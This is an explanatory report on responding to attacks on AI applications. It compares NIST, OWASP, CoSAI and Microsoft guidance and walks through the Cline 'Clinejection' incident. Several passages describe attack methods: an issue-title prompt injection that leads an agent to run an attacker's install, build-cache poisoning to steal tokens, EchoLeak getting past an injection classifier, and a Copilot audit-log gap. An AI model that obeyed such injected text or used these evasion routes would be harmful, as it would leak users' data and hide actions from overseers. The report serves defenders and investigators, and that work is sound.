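# Incident Response for Attacks on AI Applications: Containment, Damage Assessment, Remediation and Updated Defences

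## What is an attack on an AI application, and what does responding to one involve?

Incident response is the work of establishing what happened in an attack on an organisation's computer systems, stopping the harm, removing the cause and restoring service. Security teams developed the practice to deal with malware, stolen passwords and software bugs. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, many organisations have also started running AI applications, which are software in which a language model reads inputs and produces outputs or actions. An attacker can manipulate such an application through the text it reads, often without a bug or a stolen password. The application may then leak data, send messages nobody asked for, or store false information that causes errors weeks later.

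Much of what incident responders already know applies to attacks on AI applications, but some of it rests on assumptions about software that are not true of language models. The main guides to these differences date from 2024 to 2026.

### The parts of an AI application

One example of an AI application is an assistant that reads an employee's email and can send replies. It depends on a model, which the company running the assistant, called the deployer, usually rents from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application places before every conversation, such as to keep replies short and never send contracts outside the company.

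Suppose the employee asks whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date. The application searches the mailbox and copies the matching messages into the model's input. This step is called retrieval, and other applications do the same with manuals, tickets or web pages. Many assistants also have a memory, meaning notes from earlier sessions that the application adds to the model's input.

The model only produces text. To act, it produces a tool call, a request in a fixed format for other software to do something, such as send a message with a given recipient and body. The surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. To send the message, the program needs a machine credential, a key or token that the mail server accepts as proof that the assistant may act for the employee. An application whose model chooses and carries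 out actions this way is an agent.

Suppose a message from outside contains an instruction for the assistant, perhaps in white type on a white background, to find last month's invoices and forward them to an unfamiliar address. The application retrieves the message, and the model reads the instruction along with everything else. If the model follows it, every component has still worked as its programmers intended. The program receives a normal tool call and presents a valid credential, and the mail server records a permitted message from a permitted account.

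### Kinds of attack

The line in the supplier's message is an indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application, typically to make the model disregard or reveal the deployer's instructions in the system prompt. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the application reads, such as retrieved documents, mail or tool results. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), defines both types similarly. Indirect injection matters most where the application has tools and credentials, because the attacker can then use the permissions of whoever the assistant is working for.

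Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its safety measures should prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions. It affects the model, particularly the refusals that the provider trained into it. The boundary with direct injection is blurred because CoSAI defines injection partly as bypassing safeguards, which would cover most jailbreaks too. It helps a responder to ask whose rules the text got around, since a deployer can rewrite its own system prompt but has to go to the provider about the model's training.

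Poisoning means planting false or malicious content in a store that the system will read later. CoSAI uses the term "data poisoning" only for training data, but its sample procedures also cover poisoned memory and poisoned document collections. A deployer that rents its model is more likely to face those two. If the malicious message causes the mail assistant to note in its memory that invoices always go to the unfamiliar address, deleting the message does not end the attack, because the note remains in memory.

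Researchers have shown that attacks much like the invoice example work on commercial products. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Aim Security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email could make Copilot pass confidential data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. The researchers worded the email as if it addressed the human recipient, which got it past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts, and wrote its links in a less common format that the link filter missed. Microsoft patched the vulnerability, which was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and no customer was compromised. In another demonstration, researchers hid instructions in a web page that got OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, to fetch a user's email address from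 a logged-in session and send it to an outside site.

### The response cycle

Special Publication 800-61, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a widely used reference on incident response. Its 2012 edition described the work as a cycle. A team prepares by writing plans, assigning roles and setting up monitoring. It then detects and analyses an incident. Containment then stops further harm while the cause is still present, eradication removes the cause, and recovery brings the system back into service. Afterwards, the team reviews what happened and uses the lessons to prepare better.

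Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that edition with revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. In 2012, they write, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Now incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so a team that saves its lessons for the end shares them too late. Revision 3 therefore replaces the circular model with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern covers strategy and policy, Identify covers understanding current risks, and Protect covers safeguards. These three are part of an organisation's everyday security work and also support incident response. The response itself consists of Detect (finding and analysing possible attacks), Respond (acting on them) and Recover (restoring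 what they affected). Improvement, a category within Identify, collects lessons from all six functions at any time.

The first two columns below give NIST's mapping from the old phases to the new functions, and the third applies it to the mail assistant.

| Phase in the 2012 edition | Functions in revision 3 | For the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Decide who may switch it off; list its mailboxes, tools and credentials; restrict whom it can write to |
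| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement) | Notice the odd outgoing message and work out which text led to it |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) | Block sending, remove the malicious message and any memory it left, then allow sending again |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) | Change the filters, permissions or design |

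The older phases are still in use, and Nelson and colleagues let organisations choose the model that suits them. CoSAI uses both models, in a quick-start table built on the functions and a five-phase plan that runs from preparation to post-incident activities.

Revision 3 also narrowed its scope, on the grounds that the details of handling incidents change too often, and differ too much between technologies, for a single fixed document to cover. It lists outcomes, with a priority for each and recommendations for some. A team with a hijacked mail assistant will learn from it that someone needs the authority to shut services down, but not how to tell whether the assistant's memory is safe to keep.

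Nelson and colleagues use the definition of an incident from US federal law, which is, in short, an occurrence that unlawfully harms or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks security policy or threatens to. They distinguish this from an event, which is anything observable that happens on a system, and note that telling whether a worrying event is an incident often takes further analysis. That analysis can be difficult for AI applications. A malicious email that an AI assistant read and ignored looks like only an event, but the same email might succeed tomorrow, so responders also have to consider whether it is an imminent threat.

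### Where ordinary practice stops working

In a conventional investigation, as described in a 2026 Microsoft security blog post, responders replay what happened, trace the path through the code, find the defect and patch it. The same input gives the same bad output every time, so they can show that the patch works. Each of these steps is harder when the software is a language model.

There may be no defective line of code behind an attack on an AI application. OWASP says an attacker can get information out by changing the meaning of an input, without needing flawed code. Microsoft adds that bad behaviour can come from a combination of training data, later fine-tuning, what the user wrote and what the application retrieved, and that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one. It advises teams to plan for this so that work does not stall while people wait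 for certainty.

Many incidents will involve ordinary software faults as well. EchoLeak succeeded partly because a link filter missed one link format, a fault Microsoft could patch. OWASP also describe MathGPT, a prototype that answered mathematics questions by having a model write Python code and then running it. Researchers were able to make it print a secret key with a malicious prompt partly because the program ran the code without enough isolation. Fixing such faults can block a particular route while leaving the model as vulnerable to malicious prompts as before.

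Replaying the attack is also less informative than it used to be. A language model computes probabilities for each next piece of text, and the program usually picks among them at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Investigators often cannot recreate the exact input either, because the mailbox and the memory have changed since the attack. If an injection works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, ten replays will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Ten failed replays are therefore weak evidence that the report was wrong or that the problem has been fixed.

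The hardest difference to engineer away is that instructions and data share one channel. The system prompt, the employee's question and the supplier's message all reach the model in one sequence of text. Databases once had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing commands into form fields. Programmers dealt with it by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Providers mark which parts of a model's input come from the deployer, the user or a tool, and train models to weight those parts differently. But the model has learned that behaviour from examples, so it is not guaranteed in the way that a database's separation of commands and data is. OWASP compare a hijacked agent to an inadvertent insider threat, one that obeys malicious instructions a human operator would recognise and ignore.

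This changes what counts as evidence. In an ordinary intrusion, responders look for known malicious files, network addresses or login patterns. In an attack on an AI application, OWASP point out, the wording of a prompt can itself be the sign of compromise, so investigators need the text of prompts as well as the system logs, but they may not have it. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for a workshop that May, James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as ephemeral and often unlogged, and said that traditional methods were not designed for it. Microsoft trace part of the gap to privacy defaults, such as minimal logging and short retention, which organisations adopt for good reasons but which leave investigators with less evidence.

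Microsoft also argues that harms from AI do not fit the usual categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. That is true of a chatbot that produces hateful content or instructions for a weapon, but much less true of the attacks described above. A security team can classify forwarded invoices as a loss of confidentiality and a poisoned memory as a loss of integrity.

### What carries over

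Several practices from ordinary incident response need no change. Microsoft lists clear ownership first. One person takes command, consults specialists and makes the decisions, and need not be the best engineer. This may matter more than usual with an AI application, since the people who understand the model and the people who understand the mail system probably work in different teams. Microsoft also advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel, and encouraging staff to raise the alarm early, because a late escalation can do much more harm than a needless one. Finally, it advises responders to be open about what they know, what they only suspect and what they are doing about each.

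Microsoft calls these principles tested but gives no figures or case comparisons for AI incidents, so the support for them is practitioners' experience. The other publishers evidently accept the principles too, since OWASP offers its guide as a complement to existing processes and CoSAI leaves out general incident response because others have already documented it well.

Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts with outside providers specify who does what in an incident, how information is shared and who may act on the organisation's behalf. This older recommendation is especially important for a deployer that rents its model, because the deployer depends on the provider for part of the evidence and for any change to the model, and both are hard to negotiate during an incident.

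### The published guidance compared

Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, published the earliest of the main guides in 2024. The guide is written for investigators and lists seven elements of an application to examine.

OWASP's guide followed on 28 July 2025, written by a panel of experts who had looked for public guidance and found little. It is meant for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI, and it treats attacks on an organisation's own AI systems, on its suppliers and on outside model providers separately. Its idea of an incident is very broad and includes an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, a case with no attacker. The guide lists signs of AI compromise beside signs of ordinary intrusion to help teams tell them apart. For the model itself, a shift in behaviour after retraining on new data is listed as a sign of AI compromise, and a model file missing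 after unauthorised access as a sign of ordinary intrusion.

CoSAI published their framework on 27 October 2025. It is the most procedural of these guides. It includes sample playbooks (step-by-step instructions for a given kind of incident) for injection, poisoned memory and poisoned document collections, and describes the weak points in common application designs. Some of its advice requires more control than most deployers have. Under "Recover", it recommends recreating or retraining models from trusted baselines, which a company renting a model through an online service cannot do. Other advice, such as revoking leaked keys and keeping an inventory of prompts, suits almost anyone.

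Microsoft's 2026 post is short and is more about judgement than procedure. Much of it deals with models that produce harmful content, and, unusually, it discusses the strain on staff who have to read that content for days. It also divides remediation into three stages, from quick blocks to lasting fixes.

For the attacks described here, CoSAI's framework is the most usable starting point, while OWASP's guidance is easier for newcomers to understand. Neither includes measurements of how well its procedures work. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who leads the data and cyber practice at Baker McKenzie, wrote in October 2026 that not many organisations had updated their playbooks for AI incidents, and he still recommended the year-old CoSAI framework (Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*).

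### NIST's work in 2026

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with including AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams. NIST held a workshop on this on 14 May 2026. In the opening session, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, showed the life cycle from revision 3 and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from others.

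Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing the field in two. The first category covers attacks that compromise the security of an AI system, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a criminal using a model to plan an attack, or a model encouraging a user's delusions. They planned a workstream for each. One would update cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI, and the other would write recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis on national security and public safety. This division is clearer than OWASP's single broad category, and it clearly makes the hijacked mail assistant the security team's responsibility.

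Workshop participants differed on how much needs to change. Perry assumed in the abstract that the old methods fall short. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was more reserved. As lead author of revision 3, he asked which actual incidents would justify new guidance, and pointed out that AI can be the target in an incident, a means of deception, or a force multiplier for attackers or defenders. Only the first role fits the working definition that NIST shares with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

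NIST's publications since then use a different term. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. The new name does not limit the subject to more powerful systems.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It deals with agents that take significant actions which neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take, rather than with attacks. A footnote treats actions that follow from a prompt injection as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of such an incident. Some of the practices, such as building a way to halt an agent quickly, would also help in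 responding to an attack. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks and mitigations with a focus on agents, open for comment until 18 December.

The report on the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, appeared on 2 November. The accompanying bulletin, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the update of SP 800-61 as future work, along with the collection of evidence and a clearer division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users.

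## How did one real incident run, from the first report to the final fix?

Cline, the maker of an open-source AI coding assistant of the same name, went through most of NIST's response cycle in early 2026 and made its worst mistake during containment. An agent that sorted incoming bug reports had given strangers a possible route to the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline closed the route within half an hour of the flaw becoming public, but one stolen credential still worked, and someone used it eight days later, causing little harm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and *Clinejection* (2026), by Adnan Khan, the researcher who reported the flaw, agree on most of the sequence.

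### An agent with a shell

Developers use Cline as a code editor extension or as a command-line program. They install the command-line program from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Cline's source code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or request).

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added a workflow to handle new issues. A workflow is an automated job that GitHub runs in response to an event. This one started Anthropic's model Claude, put the issue's title into the prompt and gave the model several tools, including a shell for running commands. The settings let any GitHub user trigger it.

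The maintainers had restricted the workflow in other ways. It could read the code and write on issues, but it could not change the code. According to Khan, the only secret it could access directly was a key for Anthropic's service. The publishing credentials belonged to a different workflow.

### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

An attacker could open an issue and use its title to tell the agent to install a helper package from the attacker's own copy of the Cline repository before continuing. npm packages can include scripts that run during installation, so the attacker's code would start as soon as the agent ran the install command, before the model could inspect it. Khan tried this on a copy of the repository with Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline was using, and the agent complied every time.

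The attacker's code would then run on a temporary machine with few permissions, but it could reach the build cache, where GitHub keeps files such as downloaded libraries to speed up later builds. All workflows on a repository's main branch can access this cache, even those that don't use it. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC, loaded its libraries from the cache.

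GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. The attacker's code could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine libraries, then store altered ones under the same names. Until November 2025, GitHub deleted excess entries only once every 24 hours. It now deletes them immediately, so an attacker can make the swap in a single run. Khan had already released a tool, Cacheract, that automates it.

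When the nightly workflow next loaded its libraries, the attacker's code would run with access to three publishing tokens, one each for npm and two editor extension stores, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. These tokens also worked for regular releases, because the two stores tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used the same npm package for its nightly and regular versions.

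Only the first step of this chain involves a language model. Cline and Khan both point out that the individual techniques were already known.

### The report and the first intrusion

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February, for which he received a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and started replacing its credentials.

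By then an intruder had probably been in the build system. Khan had been watching Cline's public build records and noticed that several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed unusually, with a clean-up step stopping without any output. Cacheract leaves this trace when it malfunctions. Khan wrote at the time that it was unclear whether the intruder had entered through the issue-sorting agent, though he considered it the most obvious path.

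Ten days later, Bargury (2026) filled in some of the missing history in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, after searching a public archive of GitHub activity and recovering a deleted issue from 28 January. The issue's title contained an injection closely modelled on Khan's. An unknown account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened the issue and closed it about five minutes later under the new title "user error". Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test repository had been public until recently, and the archive showed that test injections had been visible there since 2 January. Khan also came to believe that a different actor had found his test and used it to obtain the credentials, according to a later update quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, a digest of a report in The Register.

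The deleted issue is good evidence that somebody tried this route on the real repository. It does not show that Claude ran the command, that this person obtained the npm token, or that the same person used it three weeks later. Bargury could not recover the scripts the package would have downloaded. Cline explains what an attacker could have done through the agent but does not tie the theft to a particular run or account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* still says that the actor "reportedly" exploited the workflow. The timing and the match with Khan's method make the agent the likely entry point.

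### The token that kept working

On 9 February, Cline successfully replaced its credentials for the two extension stores, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens but did not display the exposed one.

On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked, and he forwarded the information to the company. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old tokens were no longer valid. On 17 February, after the unauthorised release, it sent Khan a correction admitting that he had been right and that it should have investigated his warning more carefully.

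The emails that Khan reproduces do not support the timeline in Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), in which Cline replaces the credentials a second time on 11 February. In its message that day, Cline said the credentials had been replaced, and in a later correction it traced the failure to 9 February. Snyk, a security company, discloses that it is a partner of Cline.

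The anonymous sender may have been only half right, since Cline says it had properly replaced the OpenVSX token. Cline could have checked the sender's claim by testing each token separately, without first deciding whether to believe it.

### Eight hours on npm

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. It differed from the previous release in its version number and one added instruction, which made npm install OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's computer.

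StepSecurity, a security company that monitors new npm packages, automatically flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. Likhith (2026) explains in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that earlier releases had come from Cline's automated build system with an attestation, a signed record that links a package to its source code and build. This one came from an ordinary user account and had no attestation. According to Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), Cline released the clean version 2.4.0 at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30. Deprecating a package marks it as unsuitable but doesn't remove it, and the file was still available when Plate (2026) examined it for *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*.

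Likhith counted about 4,000 downloads of the bad version. By March, a blog headline had turned this into 4,000 compromised developer machines, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeated it. The number of machines is unknown, because build servers also download packages and one machine can do so repeatedly. The count also looks like normal traffic, since Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline's package for the 30 days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported separate evidence from Microsoft's threat intelligence team, which saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

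Outside experts disagreed about the danger to those users. Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with access to files and passwords, and could give an attacker a lasting foothold. Plate found that the added instruction installed the program without starting its background service, and concluded that users did not need to change their passwords and keys. Snyk advised changing any passwords and keys that were accessible on an affected machine. Plate's assessment better matches what the package did. An LWN reader added that OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a model. The advisory rates the incident low severity.

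Because the chosen program was harmless, people have guessed at the motive. Plate thought the incident looked more like a prank than a serious attack, and Bargury thought it was a researcher's demonstration. Neither could identify the person responsible.

### Checking every release

Cline had to establish whether 2.3.0 was the only bad release. Its first audit, finished by 11 February, covered releases on the two extension stores and npm up to 9 February, including 41 npm versions, and found none that were unauthorised. That result was apparently correct, but an audit of past releases could not show whether a stolen token still worked. Cline nevertheless told Khan that users did not need to take any action.

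The second audit ran from 21 December, when the vulnerable workflow went in, to 17 February. Cline describes a different check for each kind of release:

- For the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, staff matched every version, including nightly ones, to a tagged point in the source code and to an authorised build run.
- For npm, they downloaded every package from the original exposure window, unpacked it and compared it file by file with the source code at the corresponding commit (a recorded state of the code).
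- For version 2.3.0 itself, they compared every file with the previous release. The main program was identical down to the last byte.
- They traced every change to the main branch of the code to a team member or a reviewed outside contribution.

They also checked the plugin for JetBrains editors, although it had separate credentials that the flaw had never exposed.

The audit is thorough but has one weak spot. Matching a version to an authorised build run catches a package that an outsider uploaded with a stolen token, but it would miss one that an attacker altered during an authorised run, which a poisoned cache makes possible. The file comparison covers that risk for npm, but Cline mentions no such comparison for the editor extensions. Khan noted that the regular release workflow did not load anything from the cache, so the gap concerns only the nightly extension versions. No source reports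 that a nightly version was tampered with.

### What Cline changed

Cline removed the issue-sorting workflows and decided that any future automation of this kind would have read-only access and no shell. It also stopped using the cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Anyone replacing a credential must now check the credential itself, for example by confirming that the old one no longer works, instead of relying on a management page.

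Cline now publishes to npm using only short-lived credentials that its build system obtains for each run, so there is no permanent token to steal. Snyk describes this as a change Cline made after the incident. However, Plate examined the package records and found that Cline was already using short-lived credentials and had apparently left the older tokens enabled. This suggests that the useful change was disabling the old method.

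When it published its account, Cline was still setting up a formal process for vulnerability reports, with response deadlines and a monitored inbox. It had hired outside firms to audit its build systems and was reviewing its other automation credentials. Khan had also recommended publishing nightly versions under separate names, with tokens that could not be used to publish regular releases. Cline did not list that among its changes, even though a token for either extension store would still work for all of the publisher's extensions there.

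### The decisions that mattered

The first was the choice of tools in December. Sorting issues requires reading them and perhaps adding a label or comment, and without a shell or some other way to run code, the agent could not have started the attacker's script. Limiting its tools would have been a more dependable safeguard than using a model that better resists malicious instructions. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to the same Claude tool in September 2026, and ran attacks against real workflows built on four AI products. They report that leading models increasingly resist instructions in issue text. But when an outsider proposed a code change that included a configuration file for the agent, the software could load that file as trusted instructions, and at least one severe attack succeeded against each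 of the four products.

If Bargury's reconstruction is right, Cline could have prevented the intrusion by removing the workflow during the 27 days in January between Khan's report and the suspicious issue. The company already had reason to check its inbox. Mindgard, a security firm, had reported four flaws in the Cline extension in August 2025 and sent three more emails without getting a reply. According to the timeline in Mindgard's *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025), Cline replied in late October, a day after Mindgard asked on LinkedIn for a contact at the company. Khan could have used a private test repository, which would have kept his working example from the person who apparently copied it, although other researchers had already published the general pattern.

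Removing the workflows quickly on 9 February was right, but it could not stop someone from using a token they had already taken. Testing the old npm token once would have revealed the mistake, even if the test had come only after the anonymous warning, a week before the bad release. Disabling token-based publishing on npm would have made the token useless even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

On 17 February, Cline could control only how quickly it reacted. StepSecurity's software detected in 14 minutes that the release broke Cline's usual publishing pattern. If Cline had received a similar alert and withdrawn the package within an hour, the package would have been downloaded about 500 times, at that day's average rate, instead of 4,000.

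## What must be recorded beforehand, and how is an attack recognised?

Responders can only use what somebody decided to record before the attack. StepSecurity spotted the bad Cline release within 14 minutes because it had a record of how Cline normally published, but no published evidence ties the theft of the npm token to a particular run of the issue-sorting agent.

Saul (2025) writes in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that customers lack the records an AI investigation needs, such as prompts and responses, the history of model versions and the steps an agent took. Robert Saul runs the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps cloud customers with security incidents. His slides are dated May 2025 but carry a 2026 copyright notice, so they probably come from NIST's workshop in May 2026.

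### The records and the questions they answer

CoSAI lists fields that an AI application should log and separately recommends keeping old versions of the system prompt. The table includes both and adds memory writes, which have no field of their own in CoSAI's list. The last column shows what each record might reveal about the hijacked mail assistant.

| Record | Question it answers | For the mail assistant |
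|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What did the user ask for? | The employee asked only about a delivery date |
| Retrieved documents | What other text did the model read? | The supplier's message, including the white type |
| Raw outputs | What did the model write? | A request to send invoices to an unfamiliar address |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the application do? | It sent 40 invoices, and the mail server accepted them |
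| Memory writes | What did the session leave for later ones? | A note that invoices always go to that address |
| Model and system-prompt versions | What was running, and had it just changed? | A new system prompt since Monday allows outside recipients |
| Identities | Whose permissions did the application use? | One employee's mailbox and the token for it |
| Session identifiers | Which records belong together? | The mail server's entry matches the employee's question |

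In order, these records form a trajectory log, a step-by-step account of what an agent observed and did.

The application should record the arguments of each tool call, because "email sent" could refer to either the theft or a normal reply. If someone could later edit or delete a retrieved document, the application should keep a copy as well as the file name. If it can't keep a copy, it should store a hash, a short code computed from the content, so that investigators can at least check whether a surviving file is the one the model read.

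The application should also store outputs exactly as the model wrote them because, as CoSAI notes, a rerun may give a different result. Investigators can then check whether the model wrote the attacker's address into the tool call. If it did not, they would next suspect the program that carried out the call or a stolen credential. A record of what the user saw is a poor substitute, since a filter may have removed a link and most applications hide tool calls.

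CoSAI also recommends keeping the logs of surrounding components, such as web servers and databases. OWASP advises sending all logs to the system that holds the organisation's other security logs, and making the records immutable. An agent with a shell, like Cline's, should have no permission to delete its own logs. All these records take up storage, and CoSAI accepts that most organisations will have to choose what to keep, but wants them to decide when they design the application.

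### An inventory of machine credentials

Logs show which credential an application used, but responders also need to know what else that credential can do. Saul writes that AI systems create many credentials that never appear in responders' inventories. Besides service accounts and API keys, he lists OAuth tokens (which let one service act for a user on another), trust between agents, pipeline credentials and the secrets of the software that coordinates agents. If an attacker obtains an unlisted credential, the team cannot tell what it gives access to, what its normal use looks like or how to revoke it.

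He recommends a continuously updated inventory that lists every machine credential with its permissions, its usual behaviour, the business function it supports, a human owner and a tested way to revoke it. An entry for the mail assistant might record that its token can read and send mail for 40 sales staff, and that it normally sends about 300 messages a day, nearly all to existing customers. The head of sales systems owns the token. To revoke it, an administrator cancels it and then tries to use it, to confirm that the mail server rejects it. Staff answer their own mail until a new token is issued.

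A tested procedure of this kind would probably have caught Cline's mistake with the npm token. An inventory would also have shown staff in advance that the tokens for nightly versions could publish regular releases.

Saul's evidence is his team's experience. He writes that the customers who respond fastest have prepared better in three areas, including this inventory and logging, but he gives no response times or number of cases.

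### How long to keep the logs

Saul also advises checking that logs are kept for at least the mean time to detect, the average time between the start of an attack and its discovery. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers an attack after 45, it has lost the logs from the first 15 days of the attack, which probably include the entry point.

The average is a bare minimum, however. Suppose a company took 2, 5, 10, 20 and 163 days to discover five attacks. The mean is 40 days, but a 40-day log would no longer cover the start of the slowest attack, which had the most time to do harm. It is safer to keep logs for as long as the slowest plausible detection would take, plus some time for the team to react.

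At Cline, the unauthorised release came 20 days after the suspicious issue and 58 days after the vulnerable workflow was introduced. Bargury could recover the deleted issue only because a public archive had kept a copy, and no such archive exists for a company's mailboxes. Poisoning can lengthen the delay further, because a false note in an assistant's memory may do nothing until someone asks about the subject it concerns.

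### Privacy against evidence

There are good reasons to keep less. People write to an office assistant about things like health problems and complaints about colleagues, and the assistant adds text from their mail. A store of full prompts lets administrators read all this and gives an intruder a second copy to steal. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* passes on a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show an assistant opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, even if the assistant only accessed them briefly during a search.

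Keeping the text can help distinguish a hijacked request from an ordinary one, since the user, time and file name may be the same for both. Deleting the text can also hurt the people the deletion was meant to protect, because the company may then be unable to tell them whether their data leaked.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* calls for compromise in both directions, worked out before an incident. One option is to keep metadata (who used the application, when, and what it accessed) for a long time, and the full text for a shorter time in a separate store that few people can open. Each access to the text would need approval and be logged, and an alert would stop the deletion of the sessions concerned. However, a slow attack may be discovered only after the text has been deleted. An agent that can send messages or make payments therefore justifies longer retention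 than a chatbot without tools.

### What Microsoft's audit logs contain

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant affected by EchoLeak, separates metadata from text in this way. In June, Microsoft (2026) released a playbook for investigating activity in Copilot and Azure AI services. Investigators first establish who used the system, when, and which service was involved. They then check what the system accessed, and finally interpret any alerts in light of these findings.

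TechInformed quotes the playbook as saying "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." The logs do contain the user's identity, the time, the application, the resources it accessed, identifiers for linking events and the results of some safety checks. To read the full text, investigators have to use eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal searches, or a separate data security product. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says the omission is deliberate, for privacy and security, and compares it to how the same log leaves out email contents.

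Microsoft's documentation lists the record's common fields. For each file or email, the record can show its name, its sensitivity label, whether Copilot read or changed it, and whether a detector found injected instructions in it. The record also gives the model's version and names the enabled plugins. However, it identifies each prompt and response only by a number, and the list has no field for the arguments that Copilot passed to the plugins. Investigators will therefore need other logs for an agent that acts through tools.

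Not every organisation will have all this. According to TechInformed, the playbook requires four Microsoft security products. Microsoft charges extra for audit records of other companies' AI applications. It starts keeping these records only after the customer turns on billing, and it keeps them for 180 days.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

In 2025, Copilot could read a file without the file's name appearing in the audit log. Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed this on 4 July while testing a product that used the log. He explains in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that asking Copilot to summarise a file normally produced a record with the file's name, but the record named no file if he asked Copilot not to link to it. A dishonest employee could have used this to read documents unnoticed before leaving for a competitor, and the omission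 also happened by accident. The pattern suggests that Copilot logged files when it cited them rather than when it opened them, but Korman does not report a confirmed cause.

He told Microsoft the same day. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft completed the fix on 17 August, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. When Office 365 IT Pros tried a similar request afterwards, the log listed the files. The flaw was probably at least a year old by then. heise's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, who later investigated the Cline attack, described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

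According to Korman, Microsoft said on 14 August that it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw. It had also declined to assign a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, first because customers did not need to install anything and then because it rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman concedes that the second reason matches Microsoft's policy, but thinks the policy is wrong. He argues that customers needed to know that old records might be incomplete, because companies use these logs in investigations and lawsuits, and some rely on them to comply with health privacy law.

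Korman has the better argument. Microsoft's reasons explain why customers didn't need to do anything to close the gap, but customers still had to decide how far to trust records from before the fix. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) mentions no specific harm, but this is only slightly reassuring because the flaw would also have hidden the evidence. Investigators cannot conclude that Copilot read no files just because a record from before the fix doesn't name any.

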